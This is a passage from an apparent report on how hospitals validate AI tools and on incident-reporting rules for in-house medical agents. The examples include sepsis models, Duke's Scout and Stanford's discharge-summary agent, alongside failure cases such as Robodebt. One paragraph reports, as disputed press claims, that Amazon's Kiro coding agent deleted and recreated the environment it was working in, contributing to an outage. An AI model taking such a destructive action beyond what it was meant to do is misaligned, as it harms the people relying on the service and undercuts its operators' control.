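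These results cannot be combined into a single error rate for self-certified tools because one study counts products that fail a test, another counts notes with a mistake, and a third counts products without published research. Even with a common measure, the average would depend on which products researchers happened to test, such as how many were scribes and how many were antigen tests.

None of these studies compared self-certified products with similar products that an outside body had assessed, so they also cannot show how many errors an outside check would have prevented. Researchers could now investigate this with AI scribes by giving the same new consultations to scribes with and without Class IIa certificates, then having clinicians review the notes without knowing which tool wrote them. They could include a hospital's own scribe as a third group if the hospital agreed in advance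 to publish the result.

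## How well hospitals test the AI they run

A hospital can test an AI tool on its own patients whether it built the tool or bought it. Most evidence on how often hospitals do this is about predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month. Evidence on tools built from language models is newer and comes mainly from a few large academic hospitals.

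### What hospitals say about their testing

In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reported that only 61 percent had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and that 44 percent had tested them for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race.

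Testing seems to have become more common since then. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024. These were the answers in 2024 from hospitals that used such models:

| Tested on local data for | All or most models | Some or few models | Did not know |
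|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71 percent | 11 percent | 15 percent |
| Bias | 57 percent | 17 percent | 21 percent |
| Performance after launch | 58 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent |

Very few hospitals said they had not tested any of their models. Far more said they did not know, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and nobody checked them. The survey asked what share of models the hospital had "evaluated" but set no minimum standard, so a study of 10,000 patients and a quick look at 50 charts would both count. It also accepted tests on data from anywhere in the hospital's health system, so a hospital could answer yes because another hospital in its group had done the testing. About half the hospitals did not respond. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and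 location, but could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with better testing were more willing to respond.

Hospitals that had developed tools in-house were more likely to report local tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. But money and expertise could explain much of this difference. In 2024, 76 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals. Hospitals in systems were also more than twice as likely to use models they had developed themselves.

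Training a model involves some testing, because developers need to measure its accuracy to know whether the training worked. But a hospital that builds an agent by writing instructions for a language model it bought can have something that looks finished within hours without measuring anything.

That difference matters more now that hospitals are adopting generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 percent of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Some 29 percent of those users, or about 22 percent of all hospitals, had developed some of their own tools. Richwine and colleagues think most of this development consists of modifying commercial models, for example by writing prompts. The finding that builders test more may therefore not apply to agents.

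### A sepsis model that hospitals bought

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a study that independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 63 percent, where 50 percent is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. At the alert setting the researchers studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

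*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of a sepsis prediction model with AUROCs ranging from 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 percent. One likely problem was that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from an alert based on that order.

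In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background. The new one did better at every site, with AUROCs of 82 to 92 percent, against 65 to 84 percent for the old one. This time, Epic's own figures of 83 to 86 percent were close to what outsiders found.

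The new model still needed local testing. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Even with the right settings, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

The headline figures also left out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, it gave a usable warning for about 42 percent of all patients with sepsis.

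Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. They also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

In this case, customers with their own data and no stake in the product exposed a bad tool, and the supplier later improved it. But the correction was slow and incomplete, with more than 100 organisations still using the first version in August 2025.

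### Warning systems that hospitals built

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital operator, built a model called the Advance Alert Monitor to predict which patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of 46 papers, traces its development through a series of studies involving Kaiser's own researchers. In 2020 they reported results from 19 hospitals that had introduced the system at different times. Patients whose scores were high enough for an alert were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days in hospitals using the system than in hospitals that had not yet started, after adjustment for other differences. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted the wards, so the result depends on the nurses' work as well as the model's accuracy.

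Johns Hopkins developed a sepsis system called TREWS. Its developers published a five-hospital study in 2022 that included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients' adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. This is weaker evidence than Kaiser's, because staff who respond quickly to an alert may also give better care in other ways. One of the developers, Suchi Saria, had founded a company to sell the technology.

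In an external validation, researchers tested Duke's Sepsis Watch on about 205,000 emergency visits at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The model predicted sepsis with AUROCs of 91 to 96 percent across four sites. Some of the researchers were Duke staff, so the evaluation was not fully independent. The study did not measure whether using the model improved patients' outcomes.

Wong and colleagues note that Epic's second version generally had a lower AUROC than these hospital-built sepsis models had in published studies. But AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare. At Emory, Epic's model had an AUROC of 90 percent when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, and 76 percent when they counted every score the model produced during the visit. That 14-point gap is larger than most differences between rival models.

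### Whether building locally made the difference

Local developers can choose alerts that suit their wards and persuade colleagues to respond to them. This probably helped at Kaiser and Johns Hopkins. But Sepsis Watch performed well in hospitals that had no part in building it, so a good model does not have to be local. Epic's second version improved after hospitals adjusted it to their own patients, but Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. All four sites made the adjustment, so Wong and colleagues could not say how much it contributed.

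The published successes show that hospital-built models can work well, but not how often they do. In 2024, half of the hospitals that used predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, which suggests well over 1,000 hospitals nationwide. Very few have published evidence about what happened to patients. A hospital can switch off a model that fails, and the developers have little to gain from writing a paper about it.

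Hospitals could register each model and its planned evaluation before launch, as researchers register drug trials. Anyone could then count the models whose results were never published.

### Testing hospital-built language model tools

The strongest test of a hospital-built language model tool so far is Duke's trial of its record-search tool, Scout. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports that 20 staff members from seven specialties each completed ten tasks on real patients' charts, five with Scout and five without, in random order. Tasks took about six minutes with Scout and nearly ten without it, a reduction of 37.6 percent. Senior physicians then scored the work without knowing whether Scout had been used. Work done with Scout was more complete and not meaningfully less accurate.

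The people who built Scout also ran this trial, and one physician per specialty both wrote the cases and marked the answers. Blind marking reduced the risk of bias, but a second marker from another hospital would have reduced it further. The trial measured work that staff had been told to verify, so it cannot show how accurate Scout's answers are when a tired doctor accepts them without reading them.

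Stanford tested a tool much closer to the discharge agent imagined earlier. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the university's researchers built the tool, MedAgentBrief, because nothing comparable was available when they began. For ten weeks in 2025, it drafted discharge summaries for a 24-bed unit and emailed them to the unit's 11 physicians each morning. In feedback on 100 summaries, the physicians found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, and rated 88 as having no potential for harm.

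They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

These rates may be too favourable. Physicians used the AI's text in 219 of the 384 discharges, and 88 of the 100 reviews covered those summaries. Only 12 covered the 165 unused ones, which probably included the worst. The pilot also had no comparison group working without the agent.

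Physicians in the pilot thought the agent saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but according to computer logs, it saved three minutes at most. If users can be this wrong about their own time, a hospital should not rely on their impressions of how often a tool makes mistakes.

A tool's results on one task may be a poor guide to its results on another. In *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, clinicians rated the safety of a hospital agent called Y-KNOT at 4.73 for drafting emergency discharge summaries, but only 3.88 for drafting assessments of patients before anaesthesia. In 33 of 200 ratings, clinicians judged that the anaesthesia drafts would make their decisions worse. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues found that two-thirds of an early tool's summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of another tool's shift summaries for nurses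 were.

Error rates also need a human baseline. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that physicians who revised summaries of 100 hospital stays changed 31.5 percent of the AI's text and 44.8 percent of the text other physicians had written. But the AI's summaries contained more invented statements, so they were not safer in every respect even though they needed fewer edits.

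### Using one model to check another

Doctors cannot read every answer a popular tool produces, so hospitals are using language models as judges. The judge breaks an answer into separate claims and looks for each one in the patient's record.

Duke's team tested its judge by manually reviewing 187 of Scout's claims. The judge had marked 17 as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of these. It caught all six claims that lacked proper support, two of which were true but badly cited. The other four, about 2 percent of the claims reviewed, included outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong place. None was purely invented, so Duke could report no fabrications despite Scout's mistakes.

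On this small sample, the judge worked well as a screen, but counting its flags would have given an error rate of 9 percent instead of about 2 or 3 percent. Stanford uses a similar method for ChatEHR, its record-reading assistant, and estimated 1.60 inaccuracies per summary after launch, in addition to the hallucinations described earlier. That estimate may be too high if Stanford's judge also raises false flags, but it could be too low if the judge misses errors.

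Checking claims one by one cannot reveal what an answer left out. This is a serious weakness for discharge summaries, since omissions were the most common fault in Stanford's pilot. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes using a group of language models to check whether a summary includes important facts, and reports that the group's judgements agreed well with those of physicians. A hospital would still have to decide which facts matter for each patient, which may require a clinician.

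### What hospitals monitor after launch

Duke and Stanford both ask users for ratings but receive few. Duke's users rated 4.2 percent of their interactions during the pilot, and about 5 percent of users of Stanford's ChatEHR gave feedback. People may be more likely to respond when an answer is very good or very bad, and they can't report errors they don't notice.

Stanford also built automated tasks into ChatEHR, including one that flags patients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians agreed with that tool in 81 percent of the cases where they gave feedback. This figure is close to a positive predictive value, because clinicians judge the patients the tool flags. It does not measure how many suitable patients the tool missed.

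Finding missed cases takes deliberate effort. In the invented example from earlier, the discharge agent flagged 140 of 1,000 patients and missed five real problems among the other 860. A pharmacist who checked a random tenth of those 860 charts would have about a 59 percent chance of finding none of the five, in which case the hospital could easily conclude that the agent had missed nothing.

Some of Stanford's other monitoring is better suited to faults that users cannot see. Its staff periodically re-extract the same patients' records and compare them with the original test data, which can show that a data feed has broken or that doctors have changed how they write notes. Stanford also routes all requests to language models through one gateway that logs them, according to Stanford HAI's *How to build a safe secure medical AI platform*. Duke logs every use of a saved instruction together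 with the answer, so staff who discover a fault can identify who might have relied on the affected answers.

Duke applies its most thorough checks to very little of Scout's use. Users had saved 752 instructions by August 2026, but only two had passed the full approval process, which requires continuing automated checks. Yeh and colleagues also found that 54.4 percent of tasks came from prompts that were neither saved nor reused on another patient. For those tasks, usually only the person who asked for the answer checks it.

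A hospital may soon replace even a well-tested tool. Stanford ran MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favor of a similar tool from its records supplier. The pilot's results do not apply to the replacement. Stanford's researchers plan to develop a system for evaluating vendors' tools, which would let them run the same tests on the new one.

### Why an agent is harder to validate than a laboratory test

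A laboratory test measures one thing, such as the potassium in a blood sample, so staff can list what might interfere with the result and check for it. They have no such list for an agent that accepts instructions in ordinary language. Duke's users wrote 46,485 different prompts in 11 months, and Stanford's researchers sorted ChatEHR's queries into 849 groups of medical tasks. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched one in MedHELM, a large set of medical AI tests that Stanford had used to help choose its models.

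Open-ended tasks may also have several acceptable answers. Two good doctors can write different discharge plans, so an AI's plan that differs from the doctor's is not always wrong. Evaluators have to decide which differences could hurt the patient, and they may disagree.

An agent that takes actions is also harder to test, because it changes the data it will read next. Suppose the discharge agent stops a blood thinner on Monday. On Tuesday it reads a medication list without the drug and may plan the discharge as if the patient never needed it. Testing the agent on old charts would not reveal this mistake, because those charts show what happened after the doctor's decision. The test is realistic only until the agent acts differently from the doctor.

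Actions can also go wrong when the reasoning is right. If the record system responds slowly, the agent might conclude that an order failed and place it again. Evaluators therefore have to inspect the patient's record itself, because the agent's final message would describe a sensible plan even though the record contained a double dose.

The hospital-built tools in this section mostly search, summarise, flag or draft, and a person decides what to do next, so their error rates cannot show how safely an agent would place orders. Masayoshi and colleagues found that their agent in Tokyo consistently chose the right tool for finding information, but that task is much less risky than choosing a dose.

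Finally, an agent keeps changing, because the supplier changes the language model and the hospital's own developers change the parts they built. Duke's trial of Scout ended in December 2025, and the tool became widely available in July 2026. In between, the team moved Scout's evidence check, banned dose calculations and began phasing out searches of a patient's entire history. These changes probably made Scout safer, but the trial did not test the version that most users received.

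### A staged test plan for the discharge agent

A hospital could manage these problems by giving the agent more freedom only as evidence builds. Before testing, people who did not build the agent should write down what it may do, which errors are unacceptable and what results would stop the project. If they set the pass mark after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose one the agent has already met.

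| Stage | What the agent does | Who judges it | What it must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Acts on fictional patients in a copy of the record system | Pharmacists and testers outside the development team | No forbidden action, even when systems fail |
| Silent running | Reads real charts, but the ward never sees its proposals | Pharmacists who do not know who wrote each plan | No more serious errors than doctors make, within a set margin |
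| Supervised use | Proposes orders on one ward | Doctors, with a pharmacist checking every dose | Few errors left after doctors sign |
| Wider use | Proposes orders on more wards | Reviewers checking random samples | Steady results, with new tests after each change |

A rehearsal should include difficult cases, such as two patients with the same name or a patient whose dose changed twice in a week. The testers should also deliberately cause faults, such as cutting off the laboratory results halfway through a task or delaying the reply to an order. They should run each case several times, because a language model may respond differently to the same chart. They then compare the final record with what it should contain.

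During silent running, the agent now works on current patients, but doctors write their discharge orders as usual without seeing its proposals. Pharmacists later review both sets of orders in the same format, without knowing which came from the agent. Hiding the proposals from doctors avoids the problem in the sepsis study, where alerts could influence the orders that researchers used to judge the model.

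This stage needs many patients. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 4 percent of discharges, and the hospital wants good evidence that the agent's rate is no more than two percentage points higher. If the two rates are equal, the hospital would need about 1,500 discharges to have an 80 percent chance of showing this with a 95 percent confidence interval. At 20 discharges a day, that would take 75 days. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to review each set of orders, reviewing both the doctor's and the agent's orders for every discharge would take 250 hours. That is a lot of pharmacist time, but modest for a tool that might handle 20,000 discharges a year.

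**Supervised use.** Doctors on one ward now see the proposals and must approve each order. The hospital has to measure both how many mistakes the agent makes and how many of them the doctors catch. If 2 percent of proposals contain a serious error and doctors catch 80 percent of those errors, 80 bad plans would get through in 20,000 discharges. If doctors come to trust the agent and catch only half, the number rises to 200, even though the agent is no less accurate.

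To measure this, the hospital could put known errors into practice cases and count how many the doctors notice. It should repeat the exercise after a few months, when the novelty has worn off. It should also compare the ward with similar wards that do not yet have the agent. Otherwise, it might credit the agent with an improvement that was happening everywhere. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that researchers used such a comparison to study CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that warns when patients are deteriorating.

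Before using the agent in a new ward, the hospital should run it silently there for a short period, because the ward's patients and notes may differ from those in earlier wards. Reviewers should then check a random sample of all discharges, including those that nobody complained about. A single order for the wrong patient should be enough reason to switch the agent off.

The hospital should also keep a fixed set of, say, 300 test charts, rerun them whenever the model, instructions or permissions change, and compare the results chart by chart as well as in total. Suppose the old version handled 294 charts correctly and the new one handles 287, because it fails eight that the old one passed and passes one that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those nine charts would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Staff should read all eight new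 failures, since one dangerous dose matters more than the overall score. They should also add new charts regularly, or the developers may tune the agent to the old ones.

If the hospital later wants the agent to act without a signature, it should begin with actions that staff can easily reverse, such as booking a follow-up appointment. Good results with these actions would not justify unsigned drug orders, which would need their own tests.

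A small independent hospital may lack the resources to do all of this. It could share the rehearsal stage with other hospitals that use the same record system and agent version. It would still need to do the silent running itself, because other hospitals' results cannot show how the agent handles this hospital's patients and notes. If it cannot spare a pharmacist for that work, it should limit the agent to tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

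## Who learns of a failure

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes fail, and other hospitals can protect their patients only if they hear about it. Suppose the discharge agent misreads a note and proposes ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. A doctor signs the order, and two days after going home the patient returns with serious internal bleeding. The ward knows about the bleeding at once but may take much longer to trace it to the agent, because the record shows a doctor's signature on the order.

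### Reporting to yourself in the United States

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* divides reporting between hospitals and manufacturers. A hospital that suspects a medical device contributed to a death has 10 working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless it does not know who that is. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to inform the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

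This system works reasonably well when the hospital bought the agent. If the hospital made the agent, it is the manufacturer, so it would report the bleeding to itself. The FDA would hear of the injury only if the hospital also had a manufacturer's duty to report, which is unclear because the exemption for practitioners who make their own devices may not cover hospitals. If the patient died, the hospital would have to tell the FDA regardless of who made the agent, because hospitals must report deaths as users of a device.

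All of this assumes that the agent is a device. If it meets the four criteria for decision support in the Cures Act, these rules do not require a report even after a death. The hospital is the first to judge whether the agent meets those criteria, and outsiders might never review that judgement.

The rules are weakest for faults that someone catches in time. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but a hospital that only uses the device does not have to. If a pharmacist spotted the tenfold dose and told a vendor, the vendor would have to report it to the FDA. A hospital that built its own agent could correct the instructions without telling anyone. Duke's team did publish its dosing fault, but other hospitals could not read about it until months after the fix.

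### Two EU laws that leave the same gap

In the EU, the manufacturer of a commercial device has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, or 10 if a patient dies or deteriorates seriously and unexpectedly. MDCG explains that this duty covers CE-marked devices used for their intended purpose. The health institution exemption removes this duty, along with most others, for devices that hospitals make under it. The definition of an incident also refers to "a device made available on the market", which an in-house device never is.

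Unless national law requires a report, the authority learns of an incident only if it asks the hospital, and it has little reason to ask about an agent it has never heard of.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but for three reasons it does not fill this gap.

An exempt in-house device is not high-risk under the AI Act. MDCG has promised further guidance on in-house medical AI because of its "inherent possible risks", but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does not discuss devices made by hospitals.

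Even for high-risk medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would narrow this further to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, so one overdose would not count. Limiting reports to rights breaches makes sense for a commercial agent, whose manufacturer already reports injuries under device law. For the hospital's own agent, the AI Act leaves injury reporting to device law, which leaves it to the hospital and national governments. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to change the limit as well as classify in-house devices as high-risk.

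Finally, Article 73 begins by referring to systems "placed on the Union market", while a hospital only puts its own agent into service. This wording matters more for high-risk in-house tools, such as the agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. A hospital that builds such a tool has a provider's duties, but could argue that incident reporting is not one of them. The Commission's draft describes the duty as applying to providers of high-risk systems generally, and a regulator would probably prefer that reading, so a cautious hospital would report incidents.

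For systems that Article 73 does cover, the draft would rule out some easy excuses for not reporting. It counts indirect harm, so if an AI system misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, the incident is reportable. The draft excludes incidents that result from use that is both wrong and unexpected. A vendor might try to use this exclusion by blaming a doctor who signed without reading, but vendors should expect some doctors to do that when an agent gives them 40 proposals a day.

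Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The developers of an in-house agent might rewrite its instructions within an hour of discovering the overdose, which could make the failure impossible to reproduce. They would do better to switch the agent off and save its instructions, logs and model version before repairing it.

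None of these duties applies yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, incident reporting will begin on the same delayed dates as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, but they may never learn what the hospital's agent did.

### Britain asks hospitals to report

MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines* tell hospitals to report all adverse incidents involving devices made under the exemption. Reports go through the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for collecting reports of safety problems with medicines and devices, though most hospitals in Scotland report to Health Facilities Scotland instead. The guidelines set no deadline, but under separate NHS guidance, those who adopt digital tools should report as soon as possible.

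The NHS definition of an adverse incident includes events that almost caused harm, so the tenfold dose would count as one even if a pharmacist stopped it. Of the three jurisdictions, only Britain clearly asks a hospital to report a near miss with its own device.

However, the guidelines are not law, so a hospital that didn't report a failure would mainly risk displeasing the regulator. The NHS also asks whoever reports an incident to notify the tool's developer, but when the developer works for the same hospital, this informs nobody outside it.

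The MHRA's guidelines may help the patient more directly, because they advise hospitals to tell patients when a device was made under the exemption, explain its risks and obtain their consent. A patient who knew that the hospital's own agent had helped plan the discharge could at least ask whether it caused the bleeding.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Does it cover the hospital's own agent? |
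|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for hospitals | Hospital | Deaths to the FDA and manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days | Yes, if it is a device, but the hospital is also the manufacturer |
| US rules for manufacturers | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 calendar days, or five working days if urgent | Unclear |
| EU device regulations | Manufacturer | National authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death | No, though national law may require a report |
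| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Not if it is an exempt medical device |
| British guidelines | Hospital | MHRA, or Health Facilities Scotland | As soon as possible | Yes, if it is a device, but as guidance only |

In all three jurisdictions, then, the bleeding could happen without any clear legal duty to tell a national regulator.

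### How much goes unreported

A regulator may learn of few device problems when hospitals can choose whether to report them. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that less than 1 percent of device problems in American hospitals reached the FDA. That estimate is too old to describe current practice, because Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, though a legal duty does not ensure that reports arrive.

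Many failures never reach the hospital's own incident system. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the inspector general of the US health department, compared those systems with independent reviews of Medicare patients' records. The systems had captured only 14 percent of the events that harmed patients. About six in ten events had not seemed reportable to staff. A 2025 review by the same office found that hospitals still missed about half.

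Suppose the discharge agent harms 80 patients in a year. At the 2012 rate, the hospital's incident system would record about 11 of those cases, and at the more recent rate about 40. Staff would then have to recognise that the agent was involved. An overdose that a doctor signed off on looks like the doctor's mistake, so the hospital could record all 80 injuries and still not discover that they had the same cause.

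The FDA's public database of device reports contains little about AI. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked fewer than 1,000 reports to more than 800 AI devices, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices might be very safe, or their users might not be reporting problems. The database cannot show which, because it does not record how often people use each device.

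The reports that do arrive often explain too little. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviews 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. It identifies 108 (25 percent) in which the problem might be related to the AI. Another 148 (34 percent) did not contain enough information to tell. A hospital's own developers could often find out more, because they have the agent's logs.

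Another study, *More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023), examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Most described problems with the device itself, often with the data it received. Problems with how people used the devices were much rarer but about four times as likely to involve harm. A reporting form for agents should therefore record what the doctor saw and did, as well as what the agent proposed.

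These studies cover commercial devices, which have a manufacturer with a clear duty to report. Nobody has measured under-reporting for in-house agents. It is probably worse than for commercial devices, because the same institution would have to notice the failure, admit that its own tool caused it and decide that the rules apply.

### Robodebt: five years from warning to admission

Failures of self-built systems sometimes become public, and Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case. The government used it to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year unless the person supplied other evidence.

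Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would give this person an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The system could then bill the person for benefits they were entitled to.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services knew about the problem first. In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, they advised that using averaged income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 left this advice out. The government began sending automated notices on a large scale in 2016.

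The people who received the notices exposed the wrong debts within months by sharing their cases online, and journalists reported the cases from the end of 2016. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, told senior managers that the system was treating people unfairly, but the scheme continued. According to the Royal Commission, the departments responsible misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about the legal advice when it investigated that year.

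Other warnings also stayed out of public view. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily rely on his rulings. In 2018, an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised.

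The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people under a scheme that the Royal Commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It stopped five years after the first legal advice and about three years after the public complaints began.

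Robodebt used fixed rules, so it provides little evidence of how often AI agents make mistakes. Its lesson about institutions still applies well to AI tools, because the officials who ignored the warnings could have understood the problem by reading the legal advice, without understanding the software.

### The veterans' contract tool and Amazon's coding agent

The second case came out after months rather than years. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. It used a language model to label contracts "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and the results and published its investigation in June.

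The tool processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

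Lavingia, who knew the code best, acknowledged to ProPublica that it made mistakes and said that nobody should simply follow its recommendations. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts to protect veterans' care. ProPublica's evidence shows that the tool misread contracts, but it doesn't show that the tool caused each cancellation. Staff might have chosen some of the same contracts without it. The errors became public only because reporters obtained the code. The companies that lost contracts could not have seen why the tool chose their contracts.

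Of the three cases, only Amazon's involved an agent taking actions. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud-computing business in December 2025. According to unnamed employees, engineers let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The employees also described a second incident involving an Amazon AI tool.

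Amazon disputed this account. It blamed human error, saying that an engineer had set access permissions too broadly and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of China. Amazon also denied that the second incident had affected its cloud business.

The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than they seem to. The agent could not have done the damage with narrower permissions, but a person with the permissions it had might not have chosen to delete everything. Permissions are part of an agent's design, so whoever built and deployed the complete system is responsible for both faults. But only Amazon has the logs that would show exactly what happened. Its engineers knew of the problem immediately. Customers could see that the service was down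 but not why, and the public learned of the agent's alleged role from the press about two months later.

In all three cases, insiders knew of the failure first, and people outside the institution's management made it public. These cases cannot show how long failures usually stay hidden, because researchers can study only the ones that became public. They would miss a fault that a hospital repaired quietly, for example.

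### Would mandatory reporting work?

The argument for mandatory reporting is that an institution should not decide alone whether others hear about its failures. A regulator that received reports from many hospitals could notice that several agents built on the same language model were misreading doses, even if each hospital had seen only one case and blamed the doctor. For this to work, in-house tools would have to be subject to the same reporting duty as commercial ones, and reports would have to name the model and its version.

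Opponents worry that authorities could receive too many reports, and that staff may keep quiet if a report could lead to punishment or a lawsuit. The Commission's draft warns that without a filter for seriousness, authorities could receive a flow of reports that require no action. Deadlines usually run from the day an institution becomes aware of an incident, which rewards institutions that do not look for problems.

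A legal duty to report failures might not have exposed the problem in Robodebt, because officials who misled an ombudsman might also have filed misleading reports. The duty would still have helped by forcing a named official to choose between disclosing the problem and breaking the law.

### The case for confidential reports

Supporters of confidential reporting point to aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them to NASA within 10 days, though not for crimes or accidents. People therefore have a reason to report near misses that nobody else saw.

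American hospitals can already do something similar under a 2005 law, which lets them send reports to patient safety organisations and generally keeps those reports from being used in lawsuits. The guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI also favours confidential reporting of AI problems. A resident who almost signed the tenfold dose would probably be more willing to describe the near miss to a patient safety organisation than to a regulator.

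A harmed patient learns nothing from a confidential report, and the public cannot use it to compare hospitals. Voluntary reports cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A no-blame system is designed for honest mistakes, so it would have done little about the officials behind Robodebt, who already knew of the problem.

Either system will decline if the people who report failures never hear what happened next. Members of Britain's National Commission discussed better feedback for professionals and healthcare providers who report AI incidents at a meeting in December 2025, according to MHRA's *Summary minutes*. Feedback should be easier to give for an in-house agent, because its developers could tell a nurse the same week what they had changed.

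The two approaches suit different events. The law could require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator, while near misses go to a confidential scheme that warns other hospitals using the same model. This would encourage hospitals to be open about the many small faults without letting them keep a death private. Near misses that reveal a severe danger, such as an agent trying to order drugs for the wrong patient, would be harder to classify, because a regulator might reasonably want to hear about those too.

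### When the institution already knows

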